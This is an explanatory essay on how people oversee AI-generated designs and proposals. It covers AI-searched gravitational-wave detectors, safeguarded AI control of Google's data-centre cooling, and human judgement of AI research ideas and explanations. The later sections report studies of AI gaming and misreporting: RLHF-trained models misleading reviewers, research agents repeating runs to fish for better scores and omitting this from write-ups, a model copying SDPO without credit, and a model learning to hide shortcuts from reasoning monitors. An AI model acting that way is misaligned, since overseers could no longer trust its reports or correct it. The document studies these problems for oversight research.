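Building copies of the antenna and the chips settled most doubts about them, but some designs, such as those for gravitational-wave detectors, are far too expensive to build just as a test. Gravitational waves are tiny stretches and contractions of space caused by events such as black hole collisions. Detectors such as LIGO in the United States split a laser beam, send the halves down two arms several kilometres long, and compare them when they return.

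In *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023) used AI to search for better arrangements of lasers, mirrors and other detector parts. The search found more than 50 layouts that outperformed human designs for the next generation of detectors, in simulations that included realistic limits on what experimenters can do. The researchers published the collection as a "Detector Zoo" and worked out the ideas behind layouts that had at first looked unorthodox.

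Understanding why a design works matters more here than it did for the antenna. If physicists can identify the effect that makes a layout more sensitive, they can check whether the simulator handles it properly, and perhaps reproduce it on a laboratory bench for a tiny fraction of the cost of a detector. If nobody can explain the gain, the simulation is the only evidence for it, and an overseer should want a lot more before paying for a detector with kilometres of vacuum pipe.

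Manufacturing errors are a particular worry. *Graph Neural Networks for Interferometer Simulations* (2025) notes that a detector must tolerate them, and that searching for tolerant designs takes thousands of computationally demanding simulations. That paper and *Neural surrogates for designing gravitational wave detectors* (2025) both turn to neural networks as a faster substitute, as the Princeton team did. This makes it practical to vary the conditions many times, but the results then depend on the network's accuracy.

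*Co-design of ground-based gravitational wave detector networks* (Lanchares, Mornas and colleagues, 2026) describes work at an earlier stage, in which a program chooses the length and orientation of detectors at two sites and then tunes their internal parts. The detectors are fictional and the sites are placeholders. The researchers think the method could help with real projects such as the Einstein Telescope, given precise data and realistic simulations.

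### When a gain survives the simulation gap

The simulation gap between model and world needn't be zero when an overseer is choosing between a strange design and an ordinary one. If the simulator flatters both designs equally, the better one in simulation is still the better one in reality. In symbols,

real advantage = simulated advantage − (gap of strange design − gap of ordinary design).

Suppose a strange design beats an ordinary one by 3 points in simulation, and the simulator scores ordinary designs 2 points too high. If it also scores the strange design 2 points too high, the whole advantage is real. If it scores the strange design 6 points too high, that design is actually 1 point worse. Engineers usually know a simulator's typical error for ordinary designs from years of building them. They can't assume the same figure holds for a shape unlike anything they have built, and a search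 that tries millions of shapes will tend to pick those that the simulator scores too high.

A computer scored Thompson's and Layzell's circuits as real hardware, so they had a gap between one real setting and another rather than a simulation gap in this strict sense. Bird and Layzell point out that a simulation contains only the interactions its author thought to include. A search in a simulator could never have found the radio, because nobody would have simulated the computers across the room. It could have exploited only what was in the model, including its mistakes, whereas a search on real hardware can exploit anything nearby that affects the circuit.

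The most useful check depends on where the search took place. A design found in simulation should be tested in a different simulator, if a good one exists, then built and measured. For a design found on real hardware, the overseer should ask for a second copy, made from different parts and tested in a different room with different instruments. In both cases it helps to vary the temperature, power supply and dimensions, and to compare the strange design with the ordinary one each time. The antenna kept its gain through a test like this, but Layzell's circuits failed one. Before any of these tests, the overseer can ask whether the claimed improvement is physically possible, as with GPU programs.

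Varying the conditions during the search, as the antenna's designers did, is even better. Thompson planned to do something similar by scoring every candidate on about ten chips from separate batches, held at different temperatures and supplied with different voltages. He hoped that a circuit that worked on all of them would be easier for the search to produce than one that relied on special tricks for each chip. But conditions that count towards the score become part of the specification, so the overseer would still need to test the circuit on another chip that the search had never used.

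### What these tests miss

Testing ten copies can't rule out a high failure rate. If one chip in ten would fail, ten chips chosen at random would all pass about 35% of the time. Even if one in four would fail, all ten would pass about 6% of the time. Ten passes may be enough evidence for a radio in a toy, but not for a part in a pacemaker.

Testers can vary only the conditions they think of. Engineers routinely test a circuit at different temperatures and voltages, but they may not think to test it with a soldering iron on the next bench. Moving the whole experiment to another building is crude, but it changes many conditions at once, including some that nobody has noticed. It can show that a design depends on its surroundings without anyone having to guess how.

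The antenna's designers used the same program to simulate the infinite plate and the realistic one. The second run could therefore reveal an error caused by the infinite plate, but the designers needed the chamber to detect a fault in the program itself.

A failed test can mislead too. Bird and Layzell built a simulation of the evolved oscillators that included all the stray electrical effects they expected, but the simulated circuits did not oscillate, even though the real ones did. An overseer who trusted the simulation would have wrongly concluded that the circuits could not work. Their sensitivity to new transistors was still a good reason not to manufacture them. When a simulation contradicts a careful measurement of whether something works, overseers should usually trust the measurement.

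None of these tests can check whether the requirements are right. The first ST5 antenna had met the gain requirement in the chamber, but it became useless when NASA changed the orbit. A short test also can't show how a design ages. The ST5 antennas had to last only three months, but industrial equipment has to run for years, and some problems appear only in trials in a working plant.

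## Cooling Google's data centres: a trial with limits

Google let an AI try new settings on the cooling plants of working data centres, where a serious mistake could damage the servers. At first people carried out the AI's suggestions, and later it adjusted the equipment itself. The AI worked within limits that kept a bad setting from doing much harm, so the operators did not have to understand a setting before trying it.

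Servers turn nearly all their electricity into heat. Air carries the heat to pipes of cold water, and the warmed water flows to *chillers*, large refrigeration machines, and to cooling towers, which release heat outdoors by evaporation. Operators choose *setpoints*, or target values, such as the temperature of the water leaving a chiller, and simple automatic controllers keep the equipment at those values. The setpoints affect each other. For example, running the tower fans harder gives the chillers colder water, so they have less work to do. The best combination changes with the weather and the load, and no operator could recalculate it every few minutes.

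### From advice to direct control

*DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes the first version. DeepMind trained neural networks on a site's sensor records to predict its *power usage effectiveness*, or PUE, which is the building's total electricity use divided by that of its computers. Other networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, to keep the recommendations within operating limits. At a working data centre, PUE fell sharply when the team switched the recommendations on and rose again when they switched them off. The team reported a 40% cut in the energy used for cooling.

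The effect on the whole electricity bill is much smaller. Evans and Gao equate the saving to a 15% cut in overhead, the electricity used by everything except the computers. At a site with a PUE of 1.12, overhead is 0.12 units for every unit the computers use. A 15% cut would lower the PUE to about 1.10 and the total bill by 1.6%, which is still a lot of money for a company that uses as much electricity as Google.

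According to ITPro's *Google cuts datacentre energy use thanks to AI*, Google began the trial with 1% of its servers, had expanded it to a double-digit percentage by the time of the announcement, and planned to cover all its data centres from the following year.

The operators liked the system's advice but found it laborious to carry out, and asked whether the system could do so itself. In *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (2018), Gamble and Gao announced that the system now controlled the cooling directly in several data centres, under the operators' supervision. Dan Fuenffinger, one of the operators, says in VentureBeat's *Google puts AI in charge of data center cooling systems* (2018) that automation allowed finer and more frequent adjustments with fewer mistakes. Over nine months, the reduction in energy used per unit of cooling grew from 12%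 to about 30%.

Neither comparison is conclusive. Evans and Gao show only one typical day, and the weather or the load may have differed between the hours with and without recommendations. The 2018 figure compares the plants with their own past, so it would also include the effect of better maintenance or new equipment. It also can't be compared with the 40%, because it uses a different measure and Google had narrowed the range of settings for safety.

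A later project measured the savings more carefully. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, tested a similar system with the equipment company Trane Technologies for three months at each of two sites, a university campus and a building with shops, flats and a clinic. The AI and the existing controller ran on alternate days so that both faced similar weather and demand. The researchers excluded the first two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and loads. The AI used 9% less energy on the campus and 13% less in the mixed-use building.

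Engineers had tuned the existing controllers beforehand, so the AI might save more at an average plant. But it saved least in hot weather, when the machines run near full capacity and there are fewer options to choose from, and neither test ran for a whole year.

### The safeguards, step by step

Gamble and Gao list eight safeguards but give few details. Luo and colleagues say their core algorithm was similar to Google's, and they describe it fully. (*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count Google's system as confirmed reinforcement learning, since it may simply forecast the effects of each action and pick the best. The safeguards would work the same way in either case.)

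People who know the plant set the limits first. Luo's team ended up with 59 limits on settings and 24 on measurements such as water temperature. Software can guarantee a limit on a setting by never proposing a value outside it. A limit on a measurement is harder to guarantee because the AI has to predict how the plant will respond.

Every five minutes, the software generates about 100,000 permitted combinations of 12 settings. Ten neural networks, each trained from a different random starting point, predict the energy use and the measurements that would follow from each combination. Where the networks disagree, their prediction is probably unreliable. For a measurement with an upper limit *u*, the software discards a combination unless

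*μ* + *σ* ≤ *u*,

where *μ* is the average of the ten predictions and *σ* is their standard deviation. If the water must stay at or below 45°F, a combination with a predicted peak of 44°F passes when *σ* is 0.5 but fails when *σ* is 2, because 44 + 2 = 46. The software usually then picks the combination with the lowest predicted energy use, after adding a similar penalty for disagreement.

The chosen settings go to the plant, where the local control system checks them against its own limits. This second check can stop a fault in the AI's software from causing harm, but it would miss a danger that neither set of limits covers.

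If a measurement breaks a limit by more than a set tolerance, or if no permitted combination is left, the plant goes back to its ordinary rule-based controller. Google makes this handover gradual to avoid sudden changes. Because the ordinary controller keeps the building cool, an overseer who refuses a setting loses only the energy that setting might have saved.

Operators can take over at any time. At the Trane sites, AI control began only when an operator flipped a switch, and either Trane or the researchers could turn it off merely because they felt uncomfortable with its recommendations. It then stayed off until Trane flipped the switch again.

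### Settings that surprised the operators

Google's operators learned from the advice to spread the cooling load over more machines instead of fewer, which sounds wasteful. It may save energy partly because a fan's power rises with the cube of its speed, as Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) note in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*. In the ideal case, two fans at half speed move as much air as one at full speed, using a quarter of the power (2 × ½³ = ¼). But spreading the load does not always save energy. At one of the sites that Luo and colleagues studied, two chillers used more energy than one when the load was low and less when it was high.

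Under direct control, the AI surprised the operators again by using winter weather to make colder water than normal, which reduced the energy needed for cooling. Luo's system also often chose colder tower water than the existing controller did. This increased the tower fans' power use but reduced the chillers' by more.

The AI also set a chiller to 47°F, although the supply water had to stay at or below 45°F. The chiller's own thermometer read 2°F higher than the main supply thermometer, which was used to check the limit, so a setting of 47°F gave a reading of 45°F there. The AI had learned to correct for the mismatch, and an overseer who looked only at the setting would have refused it. But the correction is right only if the main thermometer is accurate. If that thermometer read too low, the water would have been too warm while the reading stayed within the limit.

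An operator could try the colder water without knowing why it might help. The operator only needs to know that water at that temperature won't damage anything and that the meters will show whether energy use falls. If the idea is bad, the plant wastes a little electricity and the controller can change the setting five minutes later.

The design also leads the AI gradually towards unusual settings. A setting far from anything in the data would usually fail the test for disagreement. But most of the candidates in Luo's system lay close to the current settings, and the researchers retrained the networks every day, so each small step added records that made the next one easier to predict. By the time the plant reached a setting that would once have been unprecedented, the AI had data on similar ones. In 5% of its decisions, or about 14 a day, the AI explored by favouring settings whose energy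 use the networks disagreed about, though only among those that had passed the safety test.

### Why old records cannot score a new setting

Past records hold no cases of a setting that nobody has used, which makes it hard to judge a new setting from them, even though using records looks safer than trying the setting.

Rare settings already cause difficulty. Say an engineer wants to know what a plant would save by always using setting X, which the old controller chose at random with probability *q*. A standard method gives each record of X a weight of 1/*q*, so that it also stands in for the times when the controller chose something else:

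estimated saving = (1/*N*) × the sum of (saving ÷ *q*) over the records of X,

where *N* is the total number of records. In this invented example there are 1,000 records, and X truly saves 10 units every time.

| How often the controller chose X | Expected records of X | Weight of each | Typical error in the estimate | Chance of no records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 10 | 0.9 | almost 0 |
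| 1% | 10 | 100 | 3.1 | under 0.01% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 1,000 | 10 | 37% |
| 0.01% | 0.1 | 10,000 | 32 | 90% |
| Never | 0 | undefined | undefined | 100% |

If the controller chose X 0.1% of the time, the estimate is correct at 10 with one record of X, but it is 20 with two records and 0 with none. If it chose X 0.01% of the time, the estimate is usually 0, but a single record raises it to 100. The saving is always the same in this example, so all the error comes from chance variation in the number of records of X. The engineer could avoid these swings by averaging only the records of X, but would have only one or two cases to use, or none.

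Reweighting can't help with a setting that the controller never chose. Any estimate has to come from a model that assumes something about how the plant behaves at settings missing from its records. That assumption can be reasonable for a water temperature halfway between two familiar ones. It is much less reasonable for a combination unlike anything the plant has run, and an overseer needs the most help with those combinations.

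An ordinary controller follows fixed rules and keeps making the same choices, so its records don't cover most possible settings. When Luo and colleagues trained networks on such records, the networks often predicted from the conditions alone. They predicted past data well but were useless for choosing what to do. Ten networks that don't use a setting will also agree about its effect, so a test for disagreement won't reveal the problem.

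The researchers found the fault by checking the networks against known facts, such as the fact that running too many chillers at low load wastes energy. They eventually trained only on data from when the AI was in control, although they had roughly ten times as much from the old controller.

Zhan and colleagues point out that value estimates outside the data can be too optimistic, and that the errors build up as an AI bases new estimates on old ones. Searching for the best predicted result makes the problem worse, because the AI will tend to pick actions whose value it has overestimated, much as a search through GPU programs picks ones that exploit faults in the test.

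In *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, Lazic, Boutilier and colleagues (2018) measured the benefit of a little experimentation. Their system, also at Google, controlled the fans and water valves that cool a server floor. For three hours it changed each control at random, within a range that past operation had shown to be safe and with a limit on the size of each change. The researchers fitted one model to these three hours and another to a week of ordinary records, 56 times as much data, then used each to control the cooling for about a day. In periods when temperature and pressure were close to target, the system used 110 units on a combined measure of power and water with the first model, and 118 with the second.

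A third model was trained on three hours of data in which the controller always took the action it predicted would work best, and its cost was 140. So the advantage came from deliberately varying the controls, not just from letting an AI run them. Each model was tested for only a day, but the researchers found the same ranking when they compared periods with similar server loads and water temperatures.

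The same difficulty limits *shadow mode*, in which an AI receives live data and computes settings that the plant logs but doesn't apply. *LC-Opt* (2025), a benchmark for the liquid cooling of supercomputers, proposes this as a step between hardware tests and gradual use in production, so that operators can verify performance without risk. Shadow mode can show whether an AI proposes forbidden settings or behaves erratically, but it can't measure what an unfamiliar setting would save, because the plant never runs it.

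### AI cooling in 2025 and 2026

The largest recent trial with published details took place in a Chinese commercial data centre in 2024. Zhan's team trained an AI entirely on past records, with constraints from physics to improve its predictions about unfamiliar settings. The operator first let it control four of the 11 cooling units in a server room, then six, then all 11. Compared with ordinary control, the ratio of cooling energy to server energy fell by 14% to 18% with four units under AI control and by 20% or 21% with all 11.

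The AI ran for over 2,000 hours without breaking a safety limit. That is encouraging, but if violations happened at random once every 670 hours on average, about one in 20 trials of this length would still have none. On a small test rig, two competing AI methods used less energy than Zhan's but let the air get too warm. An overseer who looked only at energy use would have wrongly preferred them.

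Other companies are more cautious. Salivio (2026), in *Phaidra partners Aligned on AI data centre operations*, describes a system that checks sensor data from Aligned's data centres for early signs of faults and advises the operators, but cannot change any settings. Telecompaper's *NTT Data, Daikin begin AI cooling optimisation trial for data centres* describes a trial, due to start in July 2026, in which AI adjusts the cooling according to predicted server temperatures. *Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026), a study of supercomputer cooling, argues for combining cautious estimates from records with explicit safety checks, because operators would be reluctant to trust an optimiser whose workings they can't inspect.

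How much these systems save in general is still unclear. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) finds that use is growing and that companies report double-digit savings, but that the figures are not always comparable and may be a poor guide to savings at other operators' plants. Google's 40% from 2016 remains the best-known benchmark. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a research review, adds that studies rarely connect a prediction's accuracy to the energy it saves. Google's *Driving sustainable innovation for society* gives an average PUE of 1.09 for its data centres in 2025, against an industry average of 1.54, but many things affect that figure, so it can't show how much AI control contributes.

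### Where a safe envelope is hard to draw

A *safe envelope* is the range of settings and conditions within which operators are willing to let a controller take any action. Cooling suits this approach because temperatures change slowly, sensors are plentiful, operators can reverse most settings, and engineers know roughly what would damage the equipment. But each of these is only partly true.

A controller that acts every five minutes can usually correct a bad setting before the building gets too warm, but slower effects are a problem. Luo's networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead, and a chiller was not supposed to switch on or off more than once every two hours, so the researchers used hand-written rules to decide how many chillers to run. They left the order in which chillers take turns out of the experiment because its effects last for weeks. Wear also builds up slowly, and resetting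 a control doesn't undo it. Lazic and colleagues capped the size of each change partly because large changes may degrade the hardware over time.

The sensors at Luo's sites sometimes drifted, stuck at one value or gave physically impossible readings. Listing the dangers was also harder than expected. The managers could easily tell whether a particular situation was acceptable, but they had never had to write down every limit in advance. One temperature limit depended on six other quantities, some of which could change over time, so a fixed range for each setting would not have captured it.

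The first lists were often too strict. They sometimes left the AI with no permitted action, or forbade things the ordinary controller was already doing. Such mistakes are fairly easy to notice, but a missing limit may go unnoticed until the AI crosses it. For example, the tokamak controller kept its plasma stable by using the coils in a way that put heavy strain on the machine, which nobody had thought to forbid.

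Testing is much harder in medicine, because a new drug may do damage that remains after the patient stops taking it, some harms take years to appear, and nobody knows the dangerous dose of a truly new compound beforehand. Doctors therefore start with low doses and few volunteers. It is often possible to limit the scale of a trial even when nobody can say exactly where the danger lies, and Google did this by starting with 1% of its servers. This works only if the harm stays within the part being tested. A fault on one power line can black out a whole region within seconds, and a few genetically modified insects can spread beyond the trial if they are able to breed.

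## How well people judge ideas and explanations they did not produce

Operators of a cooling plant can try a setting they don't understand, because a meter soon shows whether it saves energy. Many proposals can't be checked so easily. When an AI suggests a research project or answers a question about a long document, the overseer may have only the AI's answer and its reasons to go on. People judge these less well than one might hope, especially when the AI was trained to win their approval.

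### Research ideas on paper and in practice

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, recruited more than 100 natural language processing researchers. Of these, 49 each wrote a research proposal on one of seven topics, such as safety or mathematics. An agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote proposals on the same topics. It generated 4,000 rough ideas per topic, only about 200 of them distinct, and kept the ones that the model itself ranked highest. A language model then rewrote every proposal in the same style, and 79 experts scored them from 1 to 10 without knowing which came from people.

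The experts rated the AI's ideas as more novel than the human ideas, with average scores of 5.64 and 4.84. The human writers may not have offered their best work. Most thought of an idea on the spot, and on average the writers ranked their idea at about the top 43% of their past ideas.

The experts barely agreed about which proposals were good. When the researchers split the reviewers into two groups, the groups' verdicts on the best and worst ideas matched 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. By the same measure, reviewers of complete papers at two AI conferences agreed 66% and 72% of the time. A proposal's overall score was closely correlated with how exciting and novel the reviewers found it, but had almost no relation to how feasible they thought it was.

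In a follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers each carry out one randomly assigned idea. Nineteen of the ideas came from people and 24 from the AI. The researchers could adjust the details of the experiments but not the central method. They spent an average of 103 hours each and wrote a short paper, which other experts reviewed without knowing where the idea came from.

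| Average score (1–10) | Human ideas, on paper | Human ideas, carried out | AI ideas, on paper | AI ideas, carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI's ideas lost their lead over the human ideas on every measure and ended up slightly behind. Their scores fell significantly further, so the first reviewers had fairly clearly overrated them. It is much less clear that the AI's ideas were worse, because with only 43 projects the final differences could be due to chance.

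Reviewers of the proposals often assumed that a method would work and asked how interesting that would be, while reviewers of the finished projects could see when a method hardly beat a simple alternative or used too much computing power. In six of the AI projects, the researchers had replaced a planned human evaluation with an automatic one, but leaving those six out doesn't change the result.

Selection probably contributed too. The agent had searched thousands of ideas for those that looked best on paper, so some disappointment would be expected from the optimizer's curse. Scores on paper were mostly weak predictors of scores after the ideas were carried out, and the AI ideas that had seemed most exciting tended to seem less exciting afterward.

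All these ideas were about prompting language models, and they came from a 2024 model. Newer models may well have better ideas, but that would not make readers better at telling good proposals from bad ones. The researchers paid $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus, so an average project cost about $2,700 plus computing time. An overseer choosing between large, unfamiliar research programmes should usually be willing to pay for a small version first.

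### Answers trained to win approval

The AI in those experiments was not trained on its reviewers' scores. But companies commonly train language models on human approval, using *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and training then pushes the first model towards answers the second rates highly.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training on human feedback produces better answers or only more convincing ones. They trained small models to write programs and to answer questions about long passages, with an argument for each answer. They had too few human ratings of programs, so they imitated a hurried reviewer by rewarding any program that passed the two easiest tests. People then judged the models' output from before and after training,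 with three minutes for each question and ten for each program.

After the model was trained, people approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of its answers, although hardly more of them were correct. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 30% to 48% for programs. For questions, it rose from 41% to 65% with one reward model and from 47% to 70% with another. With the first reward model, people misjudged 58.5% of all the answers to questions after training, more than the 50% expected from random guessing.

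These rates limit how much an overseer can learn from a person's approval. Suppose reviewers approve every correct answer, which is a generous assumption. If they also accept 41% of wrong answers, as they did before the training, approval multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by 1/0.41, or about 2.4. If they accept 65%, as they did after it, approval multiplies the odds by only about 1.5. Starting from even odds, approval would raise the chance that an answer is correct to 71% in the first case but only 61% in the second.

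The trained models learned to invent more plausible evidence and to argue more consistently for wrong answers. Their programs were also harder to read, so reviewers relied on a few tests of their own, which the programs tended to pass. In one example, a program passed every test the reviewers wrote but only 27% of the benchmark's full set. The untrained model's program passed 58% of the full set but was easier to recognize as wrong.

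When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models misled people far less often. This suggests that the reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself. The percentages are out of date, since they come from small, old models and hurried reviewers, but developers still train models on flawed imitations of human judgement.

### What research agents write about their work

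Two experiments from 2026 gave much stronger models large research tasks, and experts then studied the results closely.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI. Each AI agent had to invent a new way to train language models, using up to 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips. Epoch compared the results with SDPO, a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's gain after an adjustment for its slower training, and Claude Fable 5 made no real improvement.

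Both agents made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances of a lucky score. Fable 5 wrote in its working notes that the repeats were "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). It mentioned them only in passing in its final write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. Both agents also described their methods at length without making clear that the methods did little or came largely from existing work. Owen and Bye say the write-ups were not directly untrue, so an overseer who checked each sentence could still have got the wrong impression.

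In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers, six days and $3,000 of access to the model. The researchers who had written the unpublished papers then reviewed the agents' papers and scored them 2 and 1 out of 6. These reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and might have preferred their own approach, but their complaints were serious. For example, one agent had tried a few signals without success and concluded that no such signal could work.

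Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results. The agents had even dropped attractive claims when their experiments failed to support them. But they qualified their findings so heavily that the reviewers struggled to work out what the agents had done. As with the Epoch agents, the experts had to look beyond the write-up to judge the work. Only the Epoch agents inflated their results, perhaps partly because they had a score to beat, whereas these agents had a paper to write.

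### Cause, justification or checkable argument

An AI's explanation may describe what actually led it to a proposal, in which case researchers call it *faithful*. It may instead be a justification the AI composed after reaching the proposal in some other way. It may also be an argument that the overseer can check without trusting the AI.

A justification composed afterwards can still be a sound, checkable argument. Mathematicians often find a result by guesswork and then write a proof, and nobody rejects the proof for misdescribing how they found it. An overseer who only wants to know whether one proposal is sound can therefore rely on a checkable argument, even if it doesn't describe how the AI reached the proposal. But to predict what the AI will do next, or to tell whether it was exploiting a flaw in the specification, the overseer needs to know what actually led the AI to make the proposal.

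The reasoning that many models write out before they answer may not show what caused the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* (2025) tested this by asking models, in separate conversations, whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X. Some models tended to answer "yes" to both, each time with a plausible argument. At least one of those arguments must be wrong, and a general leaning towards "yes" explains the pattern better than either argument does. The rate of such justifications was 13% for GPT-4o-mini, 2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.04% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 when it reasoned at length. The newer reasoning models did well, but the test catches only one kind of unfaithful reasoning, so the true rates are probably higher.

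Written reasoning is more informative when a problem is too hard for the model to solve without it, because the model then has to use the text to work out its answer. But an overseer still has to be able to judge whether the reasoning is right.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, show how much faithfulness and monitorability can differ. They asked a model to find security flaws in computer code and found a pattern in its internal activity linked to the step where it identifies a flaw. Suppressing this pattern changed the model's verdict on 15 of 59 pieces of code, while suppressing random patterns changed it on 5 to 11. This is some evidence that the written step reflected a real cause of the verdict.

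Three AI judges then graded the model's analyses as correct, partially correct or incorrect, using the code, the reasoning and a reference answer. Their majority verdict matched the human experts' grade 42% of the time. Grading every analysis as correct would have matched 53% of the time. In one analysis, the model argued that null characters inside a piece of text would make a program reserve too little memory. The argument is wrong because all the relevant commands stop at the same null character, but all three judges accepted it.

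In another test, Li and colleagues added hints from a supposed authority to factual questions. An AI monitor correctly identified the cases where the hint had changed the model's answer. But a rule based only on the final answers did just as well, and the researchers could not isolate what inside the model caused the change. The monitor's success therefore did not show that the written reasoning was faithful.

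### Penalising a model for admitting shortcuts

The Epoch agents were exposed by their written reasoning, because they were more candid in their notes than in their write-ups. Developers can accidentally destroy this source of information. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any released model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. In a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), Google reports that words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent during training, while signs of shortcuts in the model's actual solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

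An overseer who counted admissions would have thought the model was becoming more honest. In a similar run where the penalty did not take the reasoning into account, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning, so the penalty was probably the cause. This was one small run, but OpenAI researchers reported much the same effect in 2025. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the run as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

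An overseer who wants to keep learning from an AI's reasoning should therefore avoid penalising the AI for what it reveals there. It is safer to penalise the shortcut when a separate check finds it. Even then, the reasoning may not remain informative. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the AI Security Institute, a British government body, reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening in the institute's tests.

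### Is judging easier than producing?

Whether people can oversee an AI that is better than they are depends partly on whether judging work is easier than doing it. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop RLHF, argues in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that checking work is much easier than producing it in almost every field of research and development. Most people who can recognise a good phone or a working vaccine could not have designed one. If the same holds for an AI's proposals, people could safely use ideas they would never have had themselves.

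Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that people cannot inspect the output of an AI much smarter than they are and determine whether its consequences will be good. His example is an air conditioner design sent back to the Middle Ages. A medieval reader could follow every instruction and still not see why cold air would come out, because the design relies on laws of physics that nobody had yet discovered.

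The medieval reader could build the machine and feel the cold air, which supports Christiano's view. But such a trial might not have revealed a slow harm. Manufacturers introduced chlorofluorocarbons around 1930 as safe refrigerants, and scientists took more than 40 years to realise that these chemicals could damage the ozone layer.

Christiano and Yudkowsky are partly talking about different proposals. Christiano appeals to experience with human research, where few people try to get a bad design past the reviewer. Yudkowsky worries about an AI that searches a huge range of options and may find one that looks good to people but isn't. Wen and colleagues' results support him on this point, since even modest training of an AI on imitated human approval made people worse at judging its answers.

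Judging can also be harder than producing. To approve a program as safe, a reviewer must rule out every serious flaw, while a saboteur needs to plant only one. Judging whether a Go move is the best available takes about as much skill as finding it. A puzzle, however, needs only one solution, which may take seconds to check. Because the difficulty of judging depends on the task, an overseer should ask whether a particular proposal comes with something that can be checked directly, such as a proof or a measurement, or whether approving it means being confident that nothing is wrong.

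Kirgis and colleagues found that AI agents could criticise research better than they could improve it. When the agents reviewed their own two papers, they raised many of the faults that human experts later found, and never recommended acceptance. But they mostly responded to the reviews by adding caveats, not by starting again. The results suggest that the agents judge research better than they produce it, but the test would need some good papers too. Kirgis and colleagues point out that both papers were bad, and a reviewer that rejects everything would have done just as well.

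### Knowing what the AI knows

Christiano does not think an ordinary reviewer can judge a highly capable AI unaided. In *The informed oversight problem* (2016) and later essays, he sets a demanding condition, roughly that the overseer should know whatever the AI knows that bears on whether its action is good. If the AI knows of a defect and the overseer does not, the overseer will reward the defective action, and training will make such actions more common.

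Plagiarism is a standard example of a flaw that even an excellent critic can miss. A writer who copies a story knows where it came from, but a judge may have to search every book in existence to find out, and could reward the copy as original work.

Something close to this happened in Epoch's test. A later model, GPT-6 Astra, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. It built its method on a partial copy of SDPO and didn't mention SDPO in its account. Epoch's researchers could tell because they knew the paper well and could see that the model had searched the starting code for "SDPO". A reviewer with only the write-up could easily have credited the model with inventing the method. To avoid that mistake, the reviewer would have needed to know about SDPO, and someone with general expertise might not have.

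The condition does not require the overseer to know everything in the AI's memory. If the AI chose a chemical for its low price and ignored its colour, the overseer can ignore the colour too, unless it matters for another reason. But the condition is still hard to meet, because the overseer may not know which questions to ask. Even knowing everything the AI knows would not reveal a danger the AI had missed, so the overseer still needs trials and independent tests.

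Christiano proposes to remedy this by giving the overseer a team of AI assistants that can find and explain the relevant facts and is collectively at least as capable as the AI being judged. Whether this works depends on how much the assistants help the overseer judge.

### Debate and AI assistants

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a method in which two AIs argue for opposite answers and a person decides who is right. The hope is that an honest debater can point out the flaw in a false argument, so the judge has to assess only a small disputed point.

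*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) found that short exchanges of arguments made no real difference to people's accuracy. Longer debates worked better in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), where people debated questions about a story that the judge could not read in full. Judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% when they talked to a single expert who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

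Khan, Hughes and colleagues tested the same idea with AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Human judges reached 88% accuracy, against 60% when they answered without the story or any help. Making the debaters more persuasive also helped judges find the truth, whereas the models in Wen and colleagues' experiment had become more convincing without becoming more accurate. Much of this difference is probably because each debater faced an opponent that could rebut its claims. The debaters could also quote from the story, and software marked each quotation that matched the text, so judges could tell which quotations were real.

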